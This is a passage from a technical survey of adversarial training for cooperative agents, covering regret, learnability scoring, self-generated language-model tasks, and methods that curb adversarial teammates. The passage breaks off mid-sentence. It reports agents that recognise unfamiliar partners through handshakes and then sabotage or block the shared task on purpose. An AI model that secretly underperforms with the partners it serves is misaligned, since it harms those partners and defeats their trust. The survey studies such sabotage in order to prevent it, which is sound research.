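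Ignoring low-ceiling scenarios helped in the kitchen but causes the trouble here. The size of the rewards also matters. If the red-hatted teammate's button were worth 2 points, the adversary would schedule this teammate until the learner pressed the button more than 75% of the time.

### Refining the regret objective

Beukman and colleagues proposed to keep the worst-case regret guarantee and then use whatever freedom it leaves. They called the resulting objective Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret ("level" is their word for a scenario), and they wrote an algorithm for it named ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions. In outline it works like this:

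1. Train a learner against a regret-maximising adversary until the two settle. Save the policy and the set of levels that the adversary uses.
2. Find every history of observations and actions that could arise when this policy plays those levels. At these histories, the policy may not change any more.
3. Start a new adversary that can choose only from the remaining levels. Train the learner against it, changing the policy only at the other histories.
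4. Add the new levels to the saved set, and repeat until some adversary has used every level.

In the example, the first round produces $q = 1/2$ and uses the two teammates without hats. In the second round, the adversary has only the red-hatted teammate left. The learner sees the hat before it acts, so it can still change its behaviour with that teammate, and it learns the right button.

The guarantee follows from the restriction in step 3. The learner behaves exactly as before in the levels already used, so its regret there is unchanged. In the remaining levels it could always keep its old policy, so its worst-case regret can't rise. Beukman and colleagues also prove that, at every history it can reach, the final policy acts optimally for some consistent set of beliefs about which level it is in.

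The final policy may not have the lowest possible regret in the remaining levels. If a level looks like an earlier one at the start, the learner has to begin it the way the earlier solution does, even if another opening would be better. A stronger requirement would be the lowest worst-case regret after every history separately, but there may be no policy that meets it. Suppose two levels look identical at first, differ from the second step on, and need different first moves. The second observation identifies the level, so meeting the requirement after either observation takes the right first move for that level. But the learner has to choose its first move before it can tell the levels apart.

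### Experiments designed to stall

The experiments compared ReMiDi with prioritised replay of high-regret levels. Both used exact regret, so poor regret estimates can't explain the differences between them. A third method replayed the levels with the lowest return.

In one experiment, the learner earned 1 for pulling the correct one of 64 levers and −1 for pulling any other. The adversary could hide the answer, which also multiplied both rewards by ten. When the answer is hidden, guessing earns about −9.7 on average and a policy that knows the answer earns 10, so regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Regret-based replay trained almost entirely on scenarios with hidden answers. It matched ReMiDi in those scenarios, succeeding about 1 time in 64, but it also failed when the answer was visible, while ReMiDi was always right.

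Another experiment used four simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk while the level distorted its motor commands. In others it had to perform an arbitrary action that it couldn't observe, for a large reward or penalty. The table gives each robot's average return over ten runs when it then had to walk without distortion.

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
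| Replay of highest regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Replay of lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Replay by regret did no better than replay by low return, because the guessing levels had both high regret and low returns. In a maze experiment where the adversary could blindfold the learner, regret-based replay trained almost only on blindfolded mazes. Its learner still solved many of the ordinary test mazes, but fewer than ReMiDi's did. Stagnation is therefore less damaging when training on levels with irreducible regret also helps the learner on other levels.

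Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They acknowledge that irreducible regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every level and partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. The experiments therefore show that exact regret can produce the failure, but not how common it is.

None of the experiments involved teammates, and ReMiDi may be hard to use with them. The algorithm must determine which histories are possible in the saved levels, which Beukman and colleagues could calculate exactly in their tasks. Teammates who act partly at random make far more histories possible. One of the nine training partners in the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, plays at random. If the first adversary gives this partner any weight, every sequence of partner moves can occur, so the first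 policy becomes fixed at every history it can reach and later rounds cannot improve it.

A simpler precaution is to keep every scenario in the training mixture, as ROTATE does by sampling its stored teammates uniformly. The same Oxford group's next method dropped the regret objective.

### Choosing scenarios by learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, score a scenario by its learnability. For a learner that succeeds with probability $p$, this is

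$$p\,(1-p)$$

The score is zero in an impossible scenario, where $p = 0$, and in one that the learner has mastered, where $p = 1$. It is highest, at 0.25, when the learner succeeds half the time. Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula in three ways. The first factor is the chance that the learner has a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. In two simple settings, earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues showed that picking the task with the highest $p(1-p)$ gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The expression is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is. (It is also the factor that set the learner's speed in the example with one solvable and one impossible scenario.)

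Where the best achievable return is 1, regret is $1-p$, so learnability is regret multiplied by the success rate $p$. The extra factor removes impossible scenarios even when the best achievable return is unknown. It also removes solvable scenarios that the learner has never solved.

Rutherford and colleagues call their method Sampling for Learnability. In their single-robot navigation task, it generates 5,000 random maps, runs the current policy for 2,000 steps in each, and keeps the 100 maps with the highest learnability. The learner trains on those for 50 updates, and then the process repeats with new maps. Each selection takes 10 million steps of play, compared with about 6.6 million for the training in between. They could run this many steps because their simulator runs thousands of maps in parallel, and playing is much faster than updating the policy. Mead and colleagues give the number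 of trial games as a reason to look for a better regret estimate instead.

### What the usual regret estimates select

Rutherford and colleagues also checked whether the two common regret estimates pick out scenarios the learner can improve from. They took 2,500 navigation maps, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each map's regret estimates with its learnability and success rate. The estimate based on the best return so far did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. The other estimate, positive value loss, correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to maps the learner had already solved.

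The maps each method stored during training reflect this. ACCEL, in the table, is a version of level replay that also makes small random changes to stored levels.

| Source of training levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 0.01 | 69% |
| Replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| Replay, best return so far | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, best return so far | 0.01 | 97% |
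| Sampling for Learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The levels chosen by estimated regret were hardly more learnable than random ones. In each of the replay and ACCEL collections, the learner's median success rate was at least 95%, so it had little left to learn from most of the levels. These levels had almost no regret, even though the method is meant to maximise it.

The robustness test generated 10,000 random but solvable levels, found the ones where each learner did worst, and measured its success rate on them in fresh games. Sampling for Learnability did best on this test in single-robot navigation and in a standard maze game, though most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes. On the navigation task, the only other method that did about as well was replay by exact regret, which used $1-p$ as the score on levels known to be solvable. So regret itself worked well as an objective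 here, and the problem was in the estimates of it. Replay with the same score did poorly when it could also choose unsolvable levels, because $1-p$ is highest on levels that nobody can solve.

In one of the tasks, four robots have to cross a map to separate goals without colliding, and each receives a mixture of its own reward and the team's. A map's learnability is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the robots. Over five runs, Sampling for Learnability beat every regret-based method, both on random maps and on hand-designed ones with up to ten robots. The regret-based methods did no better than training on random maps. The comparison gave each method the same number of updates but did not count the extra trial games. All the robots also learned together, so the result is little evidence of how they would do with unfamiliar teammates. Nobody has a measure of exact regret in this task to compare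 with.

### What learnability gives up

The solution of the regret game limits the learner's regret in every training scenario. Choosing scenarios by learnability gives no such limit.

Suppose a learner succeeds with one partner in 50% of games and with another in 2%. The learnability scores are 0.25 and about 0.02. A program that always picks the partner with the higher score won't train the learner with the second partner until the learner succeeds with the first in 98% of games. A regret-maximising adversary would start with the second partner, if success with that partner is possible.

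The problem is worse in the two-object game. A learner that takes the first object with probability $q$ succeeds with probability $1-q$ with one teammate and $q$ with the other, so learnability is $q(1-q)$ for both. If the program schedules tied scenarios equally often, the learner's average success rate is one half whatever $q$ is. A learner that starts at $q = 0.9$ therefore gets no training signal to change, and its regret with the first teammate stays at 0.9. Under regret training, the adversary would have pushed $q$ back towards one half.

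Learnability also doesn't distinguish irreducible regret from regret that training can reduce. At $q = 1/2$ both teammates have the highest possible score, while the red-hatted teammate, with whom the learner succeeds 10% of the time, scores 0.09. The program would keep scheduling the two teammates from whom the learner can learn nothing more. Inconsistent results raise the score whether they come from incomplete learning, a hidden fact or luck. For example, a scenario decided by a fair coin toss has a learnability of 0.25 however long the learner trains.

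Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks without random events where the result is either success or failure, which excludes the coin toss but not the two-object game. For tasks with graded scores they suggest using the variance of the return. In a cooking game, that variance would be zero with the permanent blocker, as it should be, but it would also be high with a partner who is merely erratic. (Training for competitive games has a related device, which weights opponents by how often the learner beats them.)

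### Language models that write their own tasks

The same choice of score arises in training language models. In one approach, a model writes problems for itself or another model to solve, so that training doesn't depend on problems written by people. If the writer were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it could earn that reward by writing impossible problems. These systems give the writer little or no reward for problems that the solver always or never gets right.

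In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both parts. It writes short computer programs with inputs, and a Python interpreter runs them to obtain the outputs. The solver then has to work out the output from the program and input, an input from the program and output, or the program from examples. If $\bar r$ is the solver's success rate over several attempts, the task-writer's reward is

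$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward and write that moderately difficult tasks earn the most. The formula pays most for tasks that the solver gets right only rarely, as a comparison shows:

| Success rate | Regret, if solvable | $p(1-p)$ | *Absolute Zero* reward |
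|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reward amounts to regret, except that it is zero for tasks the solver has never solved. Mead and colleagues later added the same rule to their regret estimate for mazes. In *Absolute Zero* the rule may be stricter than necessary, since the interpreter has already produced an answer for every valid task. The tasks it excludes are therefore solvable but hard, and Zhu and Han's work with hints suggests that such tasks can be valuable. The interpreter also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, to guard against tasks that depend on luck. A program that prints the result of a fair coin toss would still pass this check half the time.

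A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already specialised in code improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on average across coding and mathematics benchmarks. The previous best model of its size and kind, trained on 57,000 problems from existing collections, scored 48.6. Rewarding the task-writer accounts for only a small part of such gains. With the general-purpose version of the model, full training raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8, while training only the solver, with an untrained task-writer, raised it to 45.4. The study didn't test rewarding the task-writer for unsolved tasks, so its results don't show how much giving no reward for them matters.

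R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) uses separate models for the two parts and has no interpreter to check answers. Its reward depends on $\hat p$, the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) gives the reward as $\min(\hat p, 1-\hat p)$, and *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives twice that, $1-2\lvert\hat p-\tfrac12\rvert$. Both peak at one half, like learnability, but the solver's most common answer may be wrong.

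In R-Zero, a question with no correct answer can be selected, because it earns the full reward if the solver's guesses split evenly between two answers. A question that the solver always gets wrong in the same way earns nothing. The solver also trains on its own most common answer as if it were correct. According to Selvendran and Zhang, R-Zero raised a small model's mathematics score by 6.49 points and its general reasoning score by 7.54. But over three rounds, the share of correct training answers fell from 79% to 63%, and the model got worse after the third.

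Selvendran and Zhang add a second reward for questions on which three solvers disagree. Two of the solvers are copies of one model with different amounts of randomness. Their solver scored 1.34 points higher on average than R-Zero's on three competition mathematics benchmarks and 0.60 points lower on easier school problems. Their task-writer had an extra round of training, so the new reward may not account for the whole difference. The new reward also has the same weakness as the original, because three solvers can disagree about a question that has no answer.

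## Why do adversarial teammates sabotage the shared task?

If an adversary is rewarded for lowering the learner's score, the simplest thing for the teammate it trains to learn is to make the shared task fail. A trainer can't protect the learner by leaving partners who make success impossible out of a training set, because the adversary trains its own teammate. Rewarding the adversary for the learner's regret instead removes this incentive in some one-step games, but the incentive can return in longer ones.

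### A teammate with a spoiling action

In the simplest case, a matrix game from Lauffer and colleagues, the learner plays A or B, the teammate plays C, D or E, and both receive the same reward.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A learner that plays A with probability $x$ has an expected return of $x$ against C, $1-x$ against D and −1 against E. A return-minimising teammate therefore always plays E, whatever $x$ is. The adversary creates the degenerate scenario itself here, whereas in the kitchen with routines A and B it could stop the learning only because somebody had included a permanent blocker.

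An adversarial teammate that sabotages the shared task loses as much as the learner does, but its training objective doesn't include that loss. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, which they define as irrational behaviour that results from an added training objective. By irrational, they mean that an agent acts against its own incentive in the original game.

Lauffer and colleagues observed this sabotage in STORM, a game where two players collect red and green coins on a grid. When the players meet, the game draws one coin from each collection, and both players score 1 if the colours match. In a version where the players couldn't see each other, the researchers took seven trained learners and, for each one, trained a teammate to minimise the shared score. None of these teammates collected any coins, so all seven learners scored zero and the test gave no information about their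 weaknesses. A learner that trained alongside such a teammate from the start scored 0.0 at the end of training, and 0.0 again with teammates that had a reason to cooperate. A learner trained by self-play scored up to 0.96 with those same teammates.

A regret-maximising teammate has no reason to play E in the one-step game. Against a learner that always plays A, action D causes a regret of 1, while C and E cause none. Playing E some of the time doesn't increase regret either, because E lowers the learner's return and the best response's return by the same amount and leaves less probability for D.

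But regret excludes only actions that hurt every partner equally. Lauffer and colleagues give another game in which the teammate can match A in two ways, one of them strictly worse than the other:

| Teammate's action | Return if the learner plays A | Return if the learner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary match for A | 1 | 0 |
| Spiteful match for A | 0.9 | −1 |
| Match for B | 0 | 1 |

If the learner plays B, its regret is 1 when the teammate plays the ordinary match and 1.9 when the teammate plays the spiteful one. The spiteful action lowers the return with the teammate's best partner by 0.1, but lowers the return with this learner by 1. Without the spiteful action, the learner would minimise its worst-case regret by playing A half the time. With it, the learner plays A about 66% of the time, and its expected return with the teammate that matches B falls from 0.50 to 0.34. The learner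 still learns, but an action that no sensible teammate would choose has changed its policy.

### What a second round adds

If the first game lasts two rounds, E becomes useful to a regret-maximising teammate. Suppose a conditional teammate plays C in the first round, then plays C again if the learner played A, or E if the learner played B. The table compares this teammate with a steady one that plays C in both rounds.

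| Learner's two moves | Return, steady | Regret, steady | Return, conditional | Regret, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| B, B | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The best response to the conditional teammate earns 2 because it never triggers E. A learner that opens with B earns 0 and then −1, so its regret is 3, the most that any teammate can cause in this game. The steady teammate causes at most 2.

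Sabotage pays because, in a state that only the learner reaches, the teammate can lower the learner's return without lowering the best achievable return.

The last two rows also show how the teammate affects learning. A learner that opens with B can recover a point by switching to A if the teammate is steady, but if the teammate is conditional, the second move makes no difference and the learner gets no training signal about how to recover from a mismatch. The conditional teammate's scenario isn't degenerate as a whole, because the learner can still learn to open with A. Its best achievable return is the highest in the game, so a trainer who checked only the best return achievable from the start would approve it.

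Opening with A helps only if the learner knows which teammate it has. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and there is also a mirror-image teammate, which plays D if the learner opened with B but plays E in every later round if the learner opened with A. A learner that guesses its first move earns 10 half the time and −9 the other half, an average of 0.5. With two steady teammates, it would average 9.5, as in the ten-round version of the two-object game. Sabotage therefore raises the irreducible regret from 0.5 to 9.5. It also wastes practice, because the learner's moves have no effect in 45% of the rounds.

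This problem seldom arises in mazes. Wang and colleagues explain that environment-design methods usually choose only the starting layout and leave the rules of movement fixed. A wall can't move in response to a wrong turn, whereas a teammate acts at every step and can respond to everything the learner has done. (A designer who could place trapdoors off the shortest route would have a similar incentive.)

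PAIRED, the regret method that did well in mazes, did poorly in STORM. Its learner scored only 0.13 by the end of training, compared with 0.98 for self-play. Lauffer and colleagues attribute the low score to sabotage too. The learner still scored 0.42 and 0.50 in later tests with cooperative but adversarial teammates, so training with regret preserved some of the learning that return-minimising training lost entirely.

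### Partners trained to be incompatible

Much of the evidence about sabotage comes from attempts to create varied training partners. A simple method is to reward agents for acting differently from one another, but two cooks who take different routes to the same onions may be following the same plan. *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) proposes measuring difference by compatibility instead. If two agents from separately trained teams work well together, they probably use the same strategy.

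The resulting approach, often called adversarial diversity, trains each team to do well in self-play and badly in cross-play, where its members play with agents from other teams. If $J(\pi,\pi')$ is the expected return when $\pi$ plays with $\pi'$, and $\pi^*$ is an agent from an existing team, a new team $\pi$ maximises

$$J(\pi,\pi) - \alpha\,J(\pi,\pi^*)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much cross-play counts. If the new team's members are best responses to each other and $\alpha = 1$, this is exactly the regret of $\pi^*$ with $\pi$ as its teammate. The objective therefore has the same incentive as the two-round game.

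Training with that incentive can still produce useful partners. Charakorn and colleagues report that their method found more solutions than competing methods in several cooperative games, and that training with the resulting partners made an agent more robust in a multi-recipe version of Overcooked.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) examines what such agents do with strangers. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which the players build five coloured stacks in number order. Each player sees the other's cards but not its own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards stacked, up to 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores 0.

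Cui and colleagues took four existing Hanabi agents and trained new agents to be incompatible with each. Their baseline was a simplified form of Charakorn and colleagues' method. The new agent played three quarters of its games with itself and the rest with the existing agent, where the rewards were reversed. They then counted how many times an agent sabotaged the game by playing a card that the information already revealed showed couldn't fit.

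| Existing agent | Score with itself | Score with the existing agent | Sabotages per game with the existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot (prefers hints about numbers) | 23.86 | 0.00 | 2.36 |
| Color Bot (prefers hints about colours) | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Clone Bot (imitates human players) | 23.90 | 0.00 | 2.17 |
| OBL (trained to avoid arbitrary codes) | 23.82 | 0.00 | 2.04 |

For comparison, OBL agents playing together make 0.057 such plays per game. The new agents caused 2.67 of the three lives lost per game. The count for Color Bot is lower because a player can rarely tell from a colour hint alone that a card can't fit. The agent trained against Color Bot played cards blindly instead, which is just as harmful but doesn't meet the strict definition.

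The agents also sabotaged games with existing agents they hadn't trained against, at a rate of 1.57 per game. Cui and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to recognise when they weren't playing with themselves and then to lose on purpose. They describe the scores with nearly every partner as close to zero. For one set of trained agents, they report twelve pairings with existing agents not used in that agent's training. The score was below 2 in ten of these pairings and about 10 in the other two, so the agents sabotaged most unfamiliar partners but not all.

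Some of the bad plays might come from unfamiliarity rather than sabotage. An agent trained only with itself may also blunder when an unfamiliar partner leads it into positions it has never seen. The comparison figure of 0.057 comes from agents playing with their own kind, so a useful control would be to count the same plays by ordinary self-play agents paired with unfamiliar partners.

Cui and colleagues' alternative method makes it harder for the agent to infer its partner's identity. At each step of training, it simulates what would happen next with a randomly chosen partner, either a copy of the agent or the existing agent, and treats the earlier moves as if that partner had made them. The resulting agents scored about 24 with copies of themselves and between 1.94 and 9.07 with the existing agents, but they made at most 0.10 sabotages per game. The agents trained against Rank Bot, for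 instance, used colour hints to mark playable cards. Two competent Hanabi players can therefore score badly together without sabotage, because they give hints different meanings.

### Handshakes

An agent needs a way to identify strangers in order to sabotage them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes agents that develop a handshake, an action whose main effect is to reveal who the partner is. In its Overcooked example, one cook puts a plate down in an odd place. A cook from the same team picks it up, while a stranger keeps fetching onions. If the plate is still there a moment later, the first cook stops cooperating, for example by doing nothing for the rest of the game.

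An invented example shows why training can favour this. Suppose a team scores 240 with itself and 200 with a stranger, and $\alpha$ is 0.25. Its objective is $240 - 0.25 \times 200 = 190$. If the team adds a handshake that lowers its own score by 5 points but lets it reduce its score with the stranger to zero, the objective rises to 235. The objective then treats the two teams as completely different, even though they may cook in exactly the same way after the handshake.

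Sarkar and colleagues argue that handshakes barely lower self-play scores, because self-play alone does little to determine what an agent does in states that its own team never reaches. Their results in a shorter game, Balance Beam, suggest a larger drop. Two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move at every step, and they score well when they land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. A first team, trained with ordinary self-play, achieved a perfect score of 2.0. With a second team, trained to be incompatible with the first, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games. The second team scored 1.616 in self-play, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to moves wasted on the handshake.

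Lauffer and colleagues also found a permanent blocker in Cramped Room, a small kitchen layout in Overcooked. Agents trained for adversarial diversity scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with the other team. In mixed pairs, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish. The low cross-play score disappeared when Lauffer and colleagues required the agents to behave rationally, so it didn't reflect different cooking strategies.

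How much this harms a learner depends on how it uses the partners. In a study with 25 people, Sarkar and colleagues tested an agent built from partners trained only for incompatibility. It scored 2.48 with human players in one kitchen, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent. The agent had learned partly by imitating games in which each partner played with its own team, so it had never faced their sabotage. A learner that has to practise with the partners directly is exposed to it. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul later reported in *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024) that minimising cross-play produces varied, specialised partners, but that they are overfit and so less useful for training.

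### What counts as sabotage?

Researchers disagree about what makes such behaviour sabotage. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work, including the papers by Cui, Sarkar and Charakorn and their colleagues, defines sabotage as behaviour that minimises the return of any partner other than the agent's best response. Lauffer and colleagues count behaviour as sabotage only if it is irrational, and they formally define a policy as rational if it is a best response to at least one possible partner.

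Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can score higher on it by becoming incompetent in states it visits with the learner. A teammate is incompetent in a state if even its best possible partner would do badly from there.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their view with a robot chef in a kitchen with a corridor one person wide. The robot cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it makes a safety stop and stays still for the rest of the game. Its best partner keeps clear and never triggers the stop. Once someone has triggered it, the robot blocks the corridor and no partner can finish a dish. The robot may have learned this from an objective that puts safety first, or from one that rewards regret, because stopping hurts the learner but not the best partner. Wang and colleagues count only the second case as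 sabotage, although the robot behaves identically in both.

The definitions give different answers in other cases too. The table applies the three tests to behaviour alone:

| Teammate | Minimises the learner's return | Best response to nobody | Incompetent in a visited state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plays C, then E if the learner opened with B | Yes, after the mistake | No | Yes |
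| Robot chef with a safety stop | Yes, after the stop | No | Yes |
| Spiteful match for A | Yes, if the learner plays B | Yes | No, if 0.9 is good enough |
| Walks anticlockwise round the corridor when the learner walks clockwise | Yes | No | No |

The last row is a strong argument against the behavioural definition. The anticlockwise cook reduces the learner's score to zero, the lowest possible, but would score 100 with a partner who also walks anticlockwise. Wang and colleagues consider such low returns desirable as long as the teammate remains competent, because they reveal a convention the learner doesn't know.

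The second row shows a gap in the rationality test. Playing E in the second round is plainly against the teammate's own interest, so it fits Lauffer and colleagues' description of self-sabotage. Yet the policy is a best response to a partner that always plays A, because the teammate never plays E with that partner. Wang and colleagues make the same objection more generally, noting that a teammate can respond perfectly to one partner and still sabotage states which that partner never visits. They also acknowledge the converse, that a competent teammate need not be optimal for anyone, as in the spiteful match.

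The paper's definition suits someone designing an objective but is less useful for judging an existing teammate. When a robot chef stops, a learner gets the same rewards whether a safety rule or an adversary caused the stop. If the learner will later work beside such a robot, it also needs practice with these stops to learn to keep its distance.

Another of their examples shows that a teammate can fail all three tests and still be worth training with. One teammate action earns the pair 5 points whatever the learner does. The other earns 1 point if the learner plays A and nothing if it plays B. A regret-maximising teammate chooses the second action. This action gives the learner the lowest return available, is never a best response and counts as incompetent at any threshold above 1 point. But only this action gives the learner a reason to prefer A to B, because the first action makes the scenario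 degenerate.

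## How can adversarial teammates be kept worth learning from?

An adversarial teammate is useful when it exposes habits the learner could change. The trainer has to rule out sabotage but still let the adversary find partners the learner plays badly with. Researchers have tried hiding its partner's identity from the teammate, requiring the teammate to be rational, rewarding it for staying competent, and choosing it from a model of cooperative play.

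### Mixed play

Adversarial diversity gives a team an incentive to recognise unfamiliar partners and sabotage games with them. Cui and colleagues address this in Hanabi by reinterpreting earlier moves, which is possible because the game hides cards. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when both players can see everything, as in their version of Overcooked.

Their own method, CoMeDi, adds a third kind of game called mixed play. For a random number of steps, the partner's moves come from a mixture of the team's own behaviour and a stranger's. The game then switches to ordinary self-play without notice, and the team trains to score well from that point on. If a cook's partner ignores the oddly placed plate, ruining the game is therefore no longer sure to increase the cook's reward.

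In the invented handshake example, an honest team's objective was 190 and a sabotaging team's was 235. Suppose mixed play adds $w$ times the points scored after the switch. The honest team averages 100 points after the switch. The sabotaging team averages 50, because the handshake has failed in half the games and the team scores nothing in those. The totals are $190 + 100w$ and $235 + 50w$, so the honest team has the higher total once $w$ exceeds 0.9.

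Sarkar and colleagues report that an agent trained with CoMeDi's partners played Overcooked better with people than agents from self-play or from a method that only rewards different-looking actions. But Lauffer and colleagues found that CoMeDi's agents still sabotaged strangers in the Cramped Room kitchen. They scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with others, and blocked the plate dispenser as agents trained without mixed play did. In a version of STORM where both players lose 0.1 points for every step that either spends in one corner square, CoMeDi's agents learned to lose many points when paired with strangers.

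Lauffer and colleagues suggest that disguise fails because sabotage doesn't always depend on recognising the partner. The one-step game with the spiteful match has no earlier moves to disguise. The spiteful match lowers a team's score with its own partner by 0.1 points and lowers the score of a stranger who plays B by a full point. Mixed play can only give the team's own score more weight here. If the stranger's score has weight 1, the spiteful match remains the better choice until $w$ exceeds 9.

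### Requiring the teammate to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues restrict the teammate's policy directly. Their rationality-preserving policy optimisation keeps any adversarial objective $O$ but admits only policies that are a best response to someone:

$$\max_\pi\ O(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{ for some partner policy } \pi'$$

In the game with actions C, D and E, this constraint removes E. If a partner plays A with probability $y$, the teammate earns $y$ from C, $1-y$ from D and −1 from E. The better of C and D always earns at least 0.5, so E is never a best response. Against a learner that always plays A, the teammate now minimises the return by playing D, the best response to a partner who plays B. The learner can improve by playing B more often, and at the only equilibrium it plays A and B half the time each and earns at least 0.5 with any rational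 teammate. The constraint also removes the spiteful match, because the ordinary match earns more with every partner.

A program can't easily check whether a neural network is a best response to some unknown partner. Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient, therefore splits the adversary's work between two agents. The teammate trains only to raise its own return, but it practises with a second agent, called a manipulator, who sits in the learner's seat. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective by choosing what the teammate learns to respond to. Each round of training has four steps:

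1. Copy the teammate and let the copy practise with the manipulator for a few updates, each of which raises the copy's return.
2. Pair the updated copy with the learner and measure the adversarial objective, such as how low the learner's return is.
3. Work out how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have altered that result by altering what the copy learned, and adjust the manipulator accordingly.
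4. Discard the copy and give the real teammate one ordinary update with the manipulator.

With teammate parameters $\theta$, manipulator parameters $\theta^M$ and a single practice update, the first three steps amount to

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\theta^M), \qquad \theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M + \alpha_M\nabla_{\theta^M} O(\theta')$$

where $\alpha$ and $\alpha_M$ are step sizes. The second gradient passes through the first update, so it includes the manipulator's influence on what the copy learns. Lauffer and colleagues call the practice updates lookahead steps. The general technique of influencing how another agent learns is called opponent shaping.

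For example, suppose the learner always plays A, the teammate plays C with probability $c$ and D otherwise, and the manipulator plays A with probability $m$ and B otherwise. The teammate's return with the manipulator is $cm + (1-c)(1-m)$, so a practice update of size 0.1 changes $c$ to $c' = c + 0.1(2m-1)$. The learner's return with the updated teammate is $c'$, which rises by 0.2 for each unit of $m$, so the manipulator lowers that return by playing B more often. Once $m$ is below one half, the teammate earns more from D and learns to play it. If the teammate could also play E, its updates would reduce the probability of E whatever the manipulator did.

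The teammate trains mostly with its manipulator but has to perform with the learner, whose behaviour may be unfamiliar. A manipulator could exploit this by leaving the teammate unprepared for situations the learner creates, so that it makes mistakes in them. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also train the teammate to cooperate with the learner, giving those games a small weight, which they call partner-play regularisation. Weights of 0.05 to 0.1 worked best for finding different strategies, and weights of 0.1 to 0.2 worked best for making agents robust. If the weight is too large, the manipulator has no influence.

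### Results with rational teammates

In the version of STORM where players can't see each other, the constraint restored most of the learning that sabotage had prevented. The learner had scored 0.0 after return-minimising training alone and 0.13 after PAIRED. The table gives scores with the constraint added, and for two comparison methods. Each trained learner also faced new rational teammates, trained either to minimise its return or to maximise its regret.

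| How the learner trained | End of training | Return-minimising attacker | Regret-maximising attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-minimising, rational | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED, rational | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity, rational | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The regret-maximising attacker found a rational teammate that held the self-play learner to a score of 0.16. The return-minimising attacker could have used the same teammate, but the one it found let the learner score 0.96. Its search had failed, so a high score against it is weak evidence of robustness. Lauffer and colleagues also note that the return-minimising attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

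With the constraint added to adversarial diversity in ordinary STORM, two teams learned to collect different colours. When paired, players from different teams first picked up mismatched coins, then noticed and collected a matching one for part of the reward. Their joint score fell but never reached zero.

In Cramped Room, the two rational teams scored 240 both with their own partners and with each other's, and Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity. That is doubtful, because another of their experiments shows that incompatible rational conventions do exist there. A self-play policy that scored 240 with itself scored only 4.6 with a return-minimising rational teammate, because the policy assumed that both cooks would circulate clockwise and the teammate went anticlockwise. The two rational teams may have scored 240 together because partner-play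 had taught them to adapt to each other.

Training with rational adversarial diversity also helped agents work with partners from separate training runs. In Forced Coordination, one cook passes onions to the other. Self-play agents trained with two different amounts of randomness were completely incompatible, but the rational agent could receive onions from almost any partner. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, rational agents from different runs scored much higher together than self-play agents did.

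The method takes a lot of computation. Adversarial diversity took about twice as long to run as training without a second team, and adding manipulators about tripled that time. Estimates of the manipulator's gradient are noisy, so the experiments needed large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training reaches a policy that is rational by their definition.

### Rewarding competence

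ROTATE, the method of Wang and colleagues, gives the adversary a reason to keep the teammate useful. In the simplest version, the adversary earns the learner's regret plus a bonus for the return the teammate could achieve with its best partner. If $V^*(\pi)$ is that return and $V^L(\pi)$ is the return with the learner, the adversary maximises

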